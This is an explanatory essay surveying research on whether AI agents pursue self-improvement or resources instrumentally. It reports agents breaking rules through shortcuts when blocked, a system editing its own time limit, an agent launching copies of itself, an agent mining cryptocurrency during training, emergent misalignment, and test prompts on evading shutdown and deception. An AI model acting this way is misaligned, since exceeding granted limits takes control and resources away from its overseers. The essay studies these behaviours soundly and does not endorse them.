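Blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcut-taking by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing the importance of the task did not raise it. The agents' choices therefore depended on whether they needed the shortcut. In the two conditions that permitted shortcuts, the rules were equally lenient, but agents took the useful shortcut 17 times and the useless one once. If they had taken shortcuts out of habit, or just because the tools were available, usefulness should have mattered much less.

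The rates are low partly because the agents had little to gain from the shortcut. When the official route was open, they completed the task in 98.9 per cent of valid runs, nearly always by that route. When it was blocked, they still didn't take the shortcut in more than four fifths of runs, and usually left the task unfinished. This is the gap in the convergence argument when an agent has several goals. A shortcut can help with the task but conflict with following the rules, and in most runs the agents followed the rules.

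The models also differed widely in how often they took shortcuts. Two Gemini models, with rates of about 17 per cent each, accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. All ten models had the same tasks and opportunities, so having a task was not enough to produce the behaviour. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 per cent of the cases, so the overall rate may not generalise to other kinds of work.

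Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had other AI models review the records of all 86 cases, and these reviewers confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 its own messages linked the shortcut to the task. Most cases therefore look like improvisation by an agent that was stuck, and the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. Agents clearly wrote that they might be in a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, though they could have suspected it without saying so.

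In a small follow-up, the researchers gave the two Gemini models the three most affected tasks again, with the official route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report problems instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the task was blocked. A reminder was usually enough to prevent the shortcut, whereas Omohundro expected drives to be hard to counteract.

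None of the shortcuts made an agent better at reasoning, programming or improving itself. A larger budget, for example, only gave an agent more resources for the current task. The experiment is good evidence that some models choose a means partly because it is useful, as a model would also have to do to improve itself for the sake of a task.

### Whether reinforcement learning encourages instrumental reasoning

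Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it might encourage whatever helps produce them, including seeking power. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts, to test whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The prompts cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of the model, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deceiving people. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and an answer counts as instrumental if it scores at least 0.5.

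Alparslan and colleagues used these prompts to study OLMo-3-7B-Think. They took measurements at more stages of training, and their results make the early rise look less certain and the later fall more convincing.

| Stage of training | Instrumental answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
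| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

More than half of the rise from 25.0 to 46.1 per cent came before reinforcement learning began. The rest was only six more prompts out of 76, and the rates at neighbouring steps were between 34 and 38 per cent, so the peak may be partly noise. By the end of training, instrumental answers had fallen from 35 at the peak to 9, and agreement between the two judges, which was lowest at the peak, had risen to 88 per cent. The rate for a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, also fell overall, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

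These results follow one model through its training, so they are easier to interpret than comparisons between finished models, which usually differ in many other ways. But they cover only one model family, trained on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, where an agent could get more reward by acquiring money or computing power, might have a different effect.

The measure has weaknesses. In one prompt, the model is given the job of organising a climate conference and asked about steps "that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that describes such steps may simply be answering the question. The researchers also capped every answer at 1,024 tokens. If later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, the cap could have cut off some answers before they reached a plan, which would lower the rate simply because of the length limit. The model also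 only had to write an answer, so the test could not show what it would do with real tools.

### What agents do without a task

An agent with no assigned task has no obvious reason to look for better methods. If it explores anyway, curiosity or the prompt might be the cause.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models without a task, three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the software restarted it with the note and its history. The agent could store memories and message a human operator, but could not run programs or act on anything outside the system.

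Agents in seven of the 18 runs built projects. One, using OpenAI's o3, devised a variation on an algorithm inspired by ants, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by tracing through the code, which it could not run. In four runs, the agents studied their own thinking. One of these agents predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong and designed a better experiment. In the other seven runs, the agents philosophised about their own nature. All six runs with GPT-5 or o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

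Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore, so its apparent curiosity may not have been spontaneous. The operator reinforced the prompt in at least one run. When an agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what it would investigate if left free. The results are therefore better evidence of how models interpret an invitation to explore than of whether they would explore without one.

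Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, found much less initiative. They placed ten models, mostly small or fairly old, among the records of imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing. In 1,800 runs, the agents received no task, only a short prompt such as "Do what you want." They had up to 50 turns and could read and write files and run simple programs. In 80.3 per cent of these runs, the agent wrote nothing and continued until it ran out of turns or time. In 18.7 per cent, it produced something or set itself a task, though much of what the agents wrote was boilerplate.

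The agents were busy but often did not explore usefully. They opened the records in 97 per cent of the runs without a task, but across the whole experiment they spent more than a quarter of their turns rereading files. The files changed only if the agent changed them, so rereading usually brought no new information, and a reward for novelty would soon have stopped encouraging it. In about a third of the runs without a task, the agents wrote that they needed an instruction. They had no way to ask for one, which probably explains some of the inactivity.

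Kozachek and Srivastava asked the agents to write a summary of the files. The agents produced something in 86 per cent of runs, but opened the records they were supposed to summarise in only half. Having a task therefore made them more productive but less inclined to look around, even though looking would have helped. This is a small example of the narrowness that the exploration view predicts, although stronger models might do better.

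#### Learning while playing

Newer models can learn a lot without a task. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents could walk, jump, move blocks and keep notes. They climbed hills, built towers, spelled out names and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Some found that throwing a block in mid-jump sent it much higher, which the designers had not known was possible.

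The researchers then gave each agent an hour on measurable tasks and compared the results with those of otherwise identical agents that had never seen the island. In one task, the experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, while the newcomers placed 3.5. In another, eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the newcomers. What the agents had learned was stored in their notes. When the researchers edited one agent's notes to remove every mention of a technique for making extra blocks, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two. Notes could also hurt performance, since another agent built taller towers after the researchers erased a false belief from its notes.

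The experiment shows that exploring without a task can make an agent more capable at later tasks, but not that the agents wanted to become more capable or that their curiosity arose without prompting. A file in each agent's workspace described it as "naturally curious" and easily bored, and the prompt instructed it to keep its notes up to date. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without that file, but the comparison of later abilities included only agents that had it. They also didn't compare 30 hours of play with 30 hours of practice at the tasks, so the results don't show that playing is the better way to learn.

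*OpenLife* (2026) offers further evidence that the set-up matters. It describes six agents that shared a chat service and at first mostly reacted to messages from people. Their default prompt called the agent a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and forbade it to acquire resources or seek power. The agents began to send mostly self-initiated messages only after the developers changed the system. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) set its own tasks and sometimes referred to its own source code, but its designers had made choosing a task a required step in its loop.

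### When agents can change themselves

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model chooses to improve itself. Each of six models could rewrite its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. It began with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In 18 of the 54 runs, the experiment's instructions gave no goal and allowed the model to stop at once. In another 18, they asked for a better version and let the model decide what "better" meant. In the remaining 18, they asked for a happier version.

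In every run without a goal, the model rewrote its prompt at least once, which is the closest these studies come to unprompted self-modification. But the experiment gave the models tools for rewriting prompts and little else to do, so using them once is weak evidence of a drive to self-modify. Most models without a goal also stopped fairly soon. Models instructed to improve kept going longer, and declared themselves finished in only seven of 18 runs, compared with 15 of the 18 without a goal.

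The rewriting often achieved little. For five of the models, Stroganov took changes from the improvement runs, generated new answers with the old and new prompts, and had the same model judge them without telling it which prompt produced which answer. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the answers were shown in reverse order.

| Model | Finished by itself, no goal | Finished by itself, told to improve | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No clear difference |
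|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o went through 101 versions in one run without deciding to stop, yet the judge did not reliably prefer any of the sampled changes. Even the first prompt a model wrote for itself beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. Poor testing was part of the problem, since no model considered, in 631 notes and explanations from the improvement runs, that an apparent gain might be due to chance. A model can therefore persist at self-improvement without succeeding, and the models that stopped early generally made better changes.

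The prompts mostly described values and behavior, such as honesty and a willingness to admit uncertainty. A better prompt can improve a model's answers, but it doesn't give the model more memory or a new learning method. Stroganov evaluated the changes only in the runs with an instruction to improve, so the study doesn't show whether models improved themselves when free to choose.

Two other systems show how easily people can build in the motive. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) starts work when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It then picks its own tasks, but from inspection and self-improvement routines that its designers supplied. *RSI-Env* (2026) instructs agents to improve themselves, either in general or at something specific. With the aim of performing better as an agent, they solved 14.6 per cent of tasks within three attempts on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line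 work, up from 12.4 per cent. With the aim of general improvement, they solved only 9.0 per cent. An agent that aimed at knowledge raised its score on a test of facts from 82 to 88 per cent but did worse on a test of scientific reasoning. For these agents, a specific goal was more useful than a broad one, but getting better at one thing could make them worse at another.

None of these studies directly measures whether agents choose to become more capable. Agents in the office tasks had a reason to seek an advantage, but the available shortcuts did not improve their abilities. The agents without a task had no work that greater ability would help with. Szeider's had few ways to change themselves beyond keeping notes, and he reports that none of them asked for greater capabilities. That is some evidence against a strong general drive to improve, but an agent that only writes philosophy may have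 little use for better tools. Stroganov's models could change themselves, but they either were told to do so or had no task that the change would help with.

### Imitation as another explanation

Language models first learn by predicting mostly human-written text, which includes laboratory notes, philosophy and stories about intelligent machines. If a prompt describes a model as an autonomous agent that is free to explore, the model may produce what such a character would plausibly write. It could then appear curious or ambitious without valuing discovery or having worked out that greater ability would help it. Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation for his agents' behaviour.

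Several results fit this explanation. The agents on the island chose human pastimes, including bowling and drawing constellations. In Stroganov's experiment, every model named curiosity as a value in most of its runs, even GPT-4o, whose revisions had no detectable effect on its answers. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without letting them rewrite anything. Each model's final prompts resembled its own direct answers more than any other model's. The rewriting seems to have expressed dispositions the models already had, so a model's description of itself as curious is poor evidence of how it will explore.

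Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples cannot alone explain their results, because the island was new and what the agents learned there helped them later. This is a good argument against simple copying, but it doesn't exclude imitation of an inquisitive person, since a model doing that would also have to respond to what it finds and could learn from it. The results on useful and useless shortcuts are ambiguous for the same reason, because a model imitating a practical employee would also prefer the useful one. A good enough imitation of someone pursuing a goal involves choosing effective means, so imitation and goal-directed behaviour can occur together.

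Imitation can also explain almost any result if people choose the role after seeing the result. Fictional AIs often seek power, but Szeider's agents did not. Someone could say the agents were imitating helpful assistants, but could also have said they were imitating fictional AIs if they had tried to escape. The general influence of human text also doesn't explain why GPT-5 always built projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophised. Those differences probably come partly from the later training that shapes each model's usual role.

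A direct test would give an agent an ordinary task and leave an optional upgrade for it to discover. Suppose the agent processes one file a minute, and its documentation describes a change to its own code that takes ten minutes and doubles its speed. The change saves time only if there are more than 20 files. With 100 files, it would shorten the job from 100 minutes to 60. Researchers would tell the agent to finish as soon as possible, and would permit the upgrade without recommending it. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in when the agent upgrades.

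| Change to the test | The agent upgrades to serve its task | The agent values discovery for its own sake | The agent imitates a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| More files, so the upgrade saves time | Upgrades much more often | Changes little | Changes if someone in that role would notice the saving |
| An unfamiliar upgrade that is plainly useless | Ignores it | Often investigates it | Depends on the role |
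| The prompt describes an inventor instead of a clerk | Changes little | Changes little | Changes a great deal |

Real models may show a mixture of these patterns. If the decision to upgrade depended on the number of files regardless of the role described in the prompt, that would be good evidence for the convergence view. To test whether the agent also plans for recursive gains, the researchers could then add a second upgrade that is worthwhile only if the first has made it easier to make.

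## Whether systems built for one task stay with it

Observation of systems in use is the remaining kind of evidence. A narrow system can become less narrow in three ways:

- *It gains skill at other tasks.* A chess program also becomes good at Go.
- *It behaves differently outside its task.* A model that people trained to write code starts answering questions about politics differently.
- *It seeks more ability or resources.* A chess program obtains a second computer so that it can win more games.

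A system built for one task gives direct evidence of a motive for self-improvement only if it seeks more ability or resources. Skill at other tasks affects whether self-improvement would succeed, since a chess program that had learned to write software could do more with its own code. Changes in behaviour matter less directly, because they may include a change in the system's goals.

### AlphaZero

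*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves and given only the rules. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a later 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

Training repeated four steps:

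1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each move a probability, p. It also predicts the result, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. A search uses these numbers to explore how the game might continue, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program plays a whole game this way against itself and records the result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce the error

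l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term falls as the predicted result gets closer to the real one. If the network predicted 0.2 and the program won, the term is 0.64; with a prediction of 0.5, it would be 0.25. The second term falls as the network's move probabilities get closer to those from the search. The third keeps the numbers in θ small.

AlphaZero comes closer to recursion than most programs that learn by practice, because a better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to copy. But people chose the error formula, the search method and the network's design, and training didn't change them. Training made AlphaZero better at chess and at generating its own training data, but not at designing learning algorithms.

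The program also explored without a curiosity reward. Its search favoured moves it had seldom tried, and the designers added random noise to the move probabilities to keep it from settling too early on familiar ones.

The evidence on skill clearly supports the view that systems built for one task stay with it. Silver and colleagues used a general learning method, with almost the same settings, for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But they trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and each copy could play only that game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

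AlphaZero is a weak test of motive. More computing power would have helped it win, since its play improved with extra thinking time, and did so faster than Stockfish's. The convergence view therefore implies that AlphaZero had a use for more hardware. But it could only make legal moves, and its network received only the board position. It would have behaved the same whether or not its goal favoured getting more hardware, which is also why conventional chess engines are poor evidence against Omohundro.

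Training on a single objective can produce a system with many skills. A program can win at chess without being able to play Go, but a program that predicts human writing does better if it can handle grammar, arithmetic and computer code. Language models therefore acquired many skills from training on that one task.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, writing, for example, that AI should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind, while the original model gave none. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the users in the training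 examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven, with some questions affected much more than others. They could partly predict which questions from the model's internal activity on each one before the narrow training. The training also shifted that activity in similar directions for the training examples and for unrelated questions. The team tried several training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example.

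Emergent misalignment is not self-improvement. People, not the model, chose the examples and ran the training. There is also no sign that the model became more capable, let alone better at producing further improvements. It wrote about AI enslaving humans but did nothing to gain power.

The finding does undermine one reason for expecting narrow systems to stay narrow. AlphaZero had no behaviour outside its game for training to change, but training a language model on one task can change how it behaves elsewhere. A developer who specialises a general model therefore can't assume that the rest of its behaviour will stay the same.

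It also gives some experimental support to Salib's warning about successors. If an agent trained a copy of itself to write faster code, the copy's goals might change too, even though every training example concerned code.

### Agents that take extra time or computing power

A few developers have reported agents that took time or computing power nobody had offered them. Each case has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have taken the resource because it helped with its goal, the set-up may have had a flaw, or the agent may have imitated what people do in similar situations.

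In 2024 the company Sakana AI described a system that wrote and ran its own machine-learning experiments. When one experiment ran past its time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The extra time served its assigned goal, and human programmers often make the same change. But the main explanation seems to be a flaw in the set-up, which put the limit in code that the system could edit. A system has little basis for distinguishing such a limit from any other setting that stops a program from finishing.

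In another run, the same system wrote a script that kept launching new copies of itself until someone stopped it. The copies did nothing for the experiment, so an ordinary programming error explains them better than a goal of gathering computing power, although the growing number of processes alone might have suggested such a goal.

A third case is harder to explain. Researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that a coding agent had used some of its processors during training to mine cryptocurrency, although mining was neither part of its tasks nor needed for them. One possible explanation is instrumental convergence, since money is useful for almost any goal, but mining that did not help with the tasks would not have earned task reward, and nothing suggests that the agent had a plan for the money. Weak restrictions made the mining possible. Imitation may explain why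 the agent tried it, since the internet contains many mining scripts and accounts of people running them on others' computers. None of the three explanations is well established.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that when an AI behaves purposefully, people are tempted to describe it in terms of ambition or fear, which can hide the actual cause. Published examples can also mislead, because developers report the striking cases and nobody counts the runs in which an agent had the same opportunity and ignored it. Checking whether agents take a resource more often when it would help is a better guide, and some models did this with the shortcuts in the office tasks.

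None of these agents used its extra resources to become more capable. Extra time for one experiment, for example, lasts only until the experiment ends. The cases are some evidence that agents will exceed limits to finish a job, but very little evidence that they will try to improve their own abilities.

### AlphaEvolve and improvement as an assigned job

AI systems already improve the equipment that produces AI when people assign them the job. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models, including Google's Gemini, to rewrite programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a cycle in which a language model makes altered copies of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, normally supplied by the user, scores the copies. AlphaEvolve keeps only correct programs that rank highly, but according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic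 Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it balances their scores against variety in features such as length and complexity. This preference for variety is in the outer loop, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists some of AlphaEvolve's results. A rule it found for assigning work to machines recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made an important routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster on average, using measured running times and no description of the hardware.

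This is a feedback loop, because faster training of Gemini could lead to better models for AlphaEvolve to use. The effect of one round is probably small. A routine that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 81 per cent of its former time (1/1.23). If, for illustration, that routine had accounted for a tenth of training time, training would be about 2 per cent shorter. To meet the strict definition of recursive self-improvement, that saving would have to make the next improvement easier to find, but the next improvement may well be harder to find.

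AlphaEvolve freed far more computing power than any of the agents took unasked, and it did so because engineers gave it that task. People also do much of the work of defining each task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people used the system for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would guide it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve has worked on mathematics, chip design and encryption because people gave it problems in each field. This fits the prediction that narrow systems stay narrow until people extend them. But AlphaEvolve, like AlphaZero, had no way to choose a new problem, so it could hardly have moved beyond its assigned tasks on its own.

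General language models now do a wider range of this work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune. Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

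### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether this speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

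METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, gives most of the figures in the table.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
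|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The figure for all developers may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the recent gain. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

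METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. That is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of the added 1, and without it the pace would be 1.2. If the true pace is only 1.4, AI assistance would account for 0.32 of the added 0.4.

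Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help rivals speed up their own work. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This matters because one of METR's main conclusions is that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

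Mowshowitz also explains why access to Anthropic made a difference. The scores of unreleased models are hard to reconcile with one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace, but someone who looks only at released models can still argue for that account. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

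#### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, methods must improve three times as fast, contributing three units a year, for overall progress to double.

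Finding better methods in turn takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

rate of improvement in methods = constant × √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, a threefold increase requires 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. That is close, but self-reports are weak evidence.

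The calculation also gives a reason to doubt that the process would run away. In this model, nine times the labour only doubles the pace, because computing power does not grow to match. Cotra nevertheless thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, since better models would speed up the researchers again. Which effect is larger depends on how fast discoveries become harder to find, and the public part of METR's assessment does not settle that.

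#### What the benchmarks leave out

Salvaggio objects that the scores come largely from tasks with checkable answers, the kind reinforcement learning trains models to solve, and that progress on these does not necessarily extend to the rest of research. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on the research questions behind unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the research. They made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

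The exploration view predicts this kind of failure. But that failure concerns agents working alone, whereas METR measured a company where people could choose the questions and abandon dead ends. An AI system can double the pace of such a company without being able to replace those people.

METR's assessment is strong evidence about success, even at the lower estimates, but almost none about motive, because Anthropic wants better models and assigns the work. Even if Claude completed every step from a single instruction, the motive could be entirely Anthropic's.

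### Drexler's account of improvement without a self-improving agent

K. Eric Drexler described an arrangement much like this several years earlier, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposes thinking of many AI services, each of which performs a task, instead of the single mind with its own goal that studies of superintelligence usually picture. AI research is a collection of tasks, such as preparing training data, writing code and comparing results, so services can gradually take it over. Better code then speeds up the training of every service, including those that write code and those that develop new services.

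On this account, recursive improvement happens in the technology as a whole. A service that speeds up training doesn't need to model the benefit to its own replacement, and like a compiler, it has no goals for its own future. The motive for improvement comes from the people who commission the work.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains that Drexler assumes someone will eventually build a self-improving agent, but thinks recursive improvement can happen before then. If he is right, the dispute over curiosity matters less for how fast AI will improve, because recursive improvement requires neither a curious agent nor an ambitious one.

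Part of this account now looks less plausible. According to the review, people would still have to apply the services' insights, and automating every part of AI research would be an odd project that nobody would choose first. But Anthropic now publishes the share of its research that Claude leads, and OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026. AlphaEvolve still looks like one of Drexler's services, since each run has a fixed problem and a scoring program. Claude fits less well because the same general model can write code, plan experiments and carry out a long task from a short prompt.

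### Whether agents could come to share the motive

The main reply to Drexler is that agents capable enough to do the research may also acquire the motive to improve themselves. One way is as a means to completing an assigned task. An agent told to speed up a training program might first build tools that make its own work faster, if it had enough time left to benefit from them. Nobody would need to tell it to improve itself, just as nobody told the hyperagents to keep notes. If computing power limits research, as in Cotra's model, the agent would also have a reason to seek more computing power. But this motive depends on the assignment and may end with it.

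Training could produce a more lasting one. If developers reward a model for making its successors more capable, the model might come to value greater capability for its own sake, since trained systems do not always pursue exactly what earned the reward. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's general behaviour, makes this more plausible, but it doesn't show that training on AI research would have this effect. The same training might equally teach a model to work within a budget and leave decisions to its supervisors, and most agents in the office tasks followed the rules.

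Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on AI research and another on equally difficult work in another field, such as chemistry. They would then give both copies the same unrelated job, with optional upgrades. If the copies took useful upgrades equally often and ignored useless ones, the job alone would explain their choices. If the copy trained on AI research also took upgrades that didn't help with the job, that would suggest it had begun to pursue improvement for its own sake.
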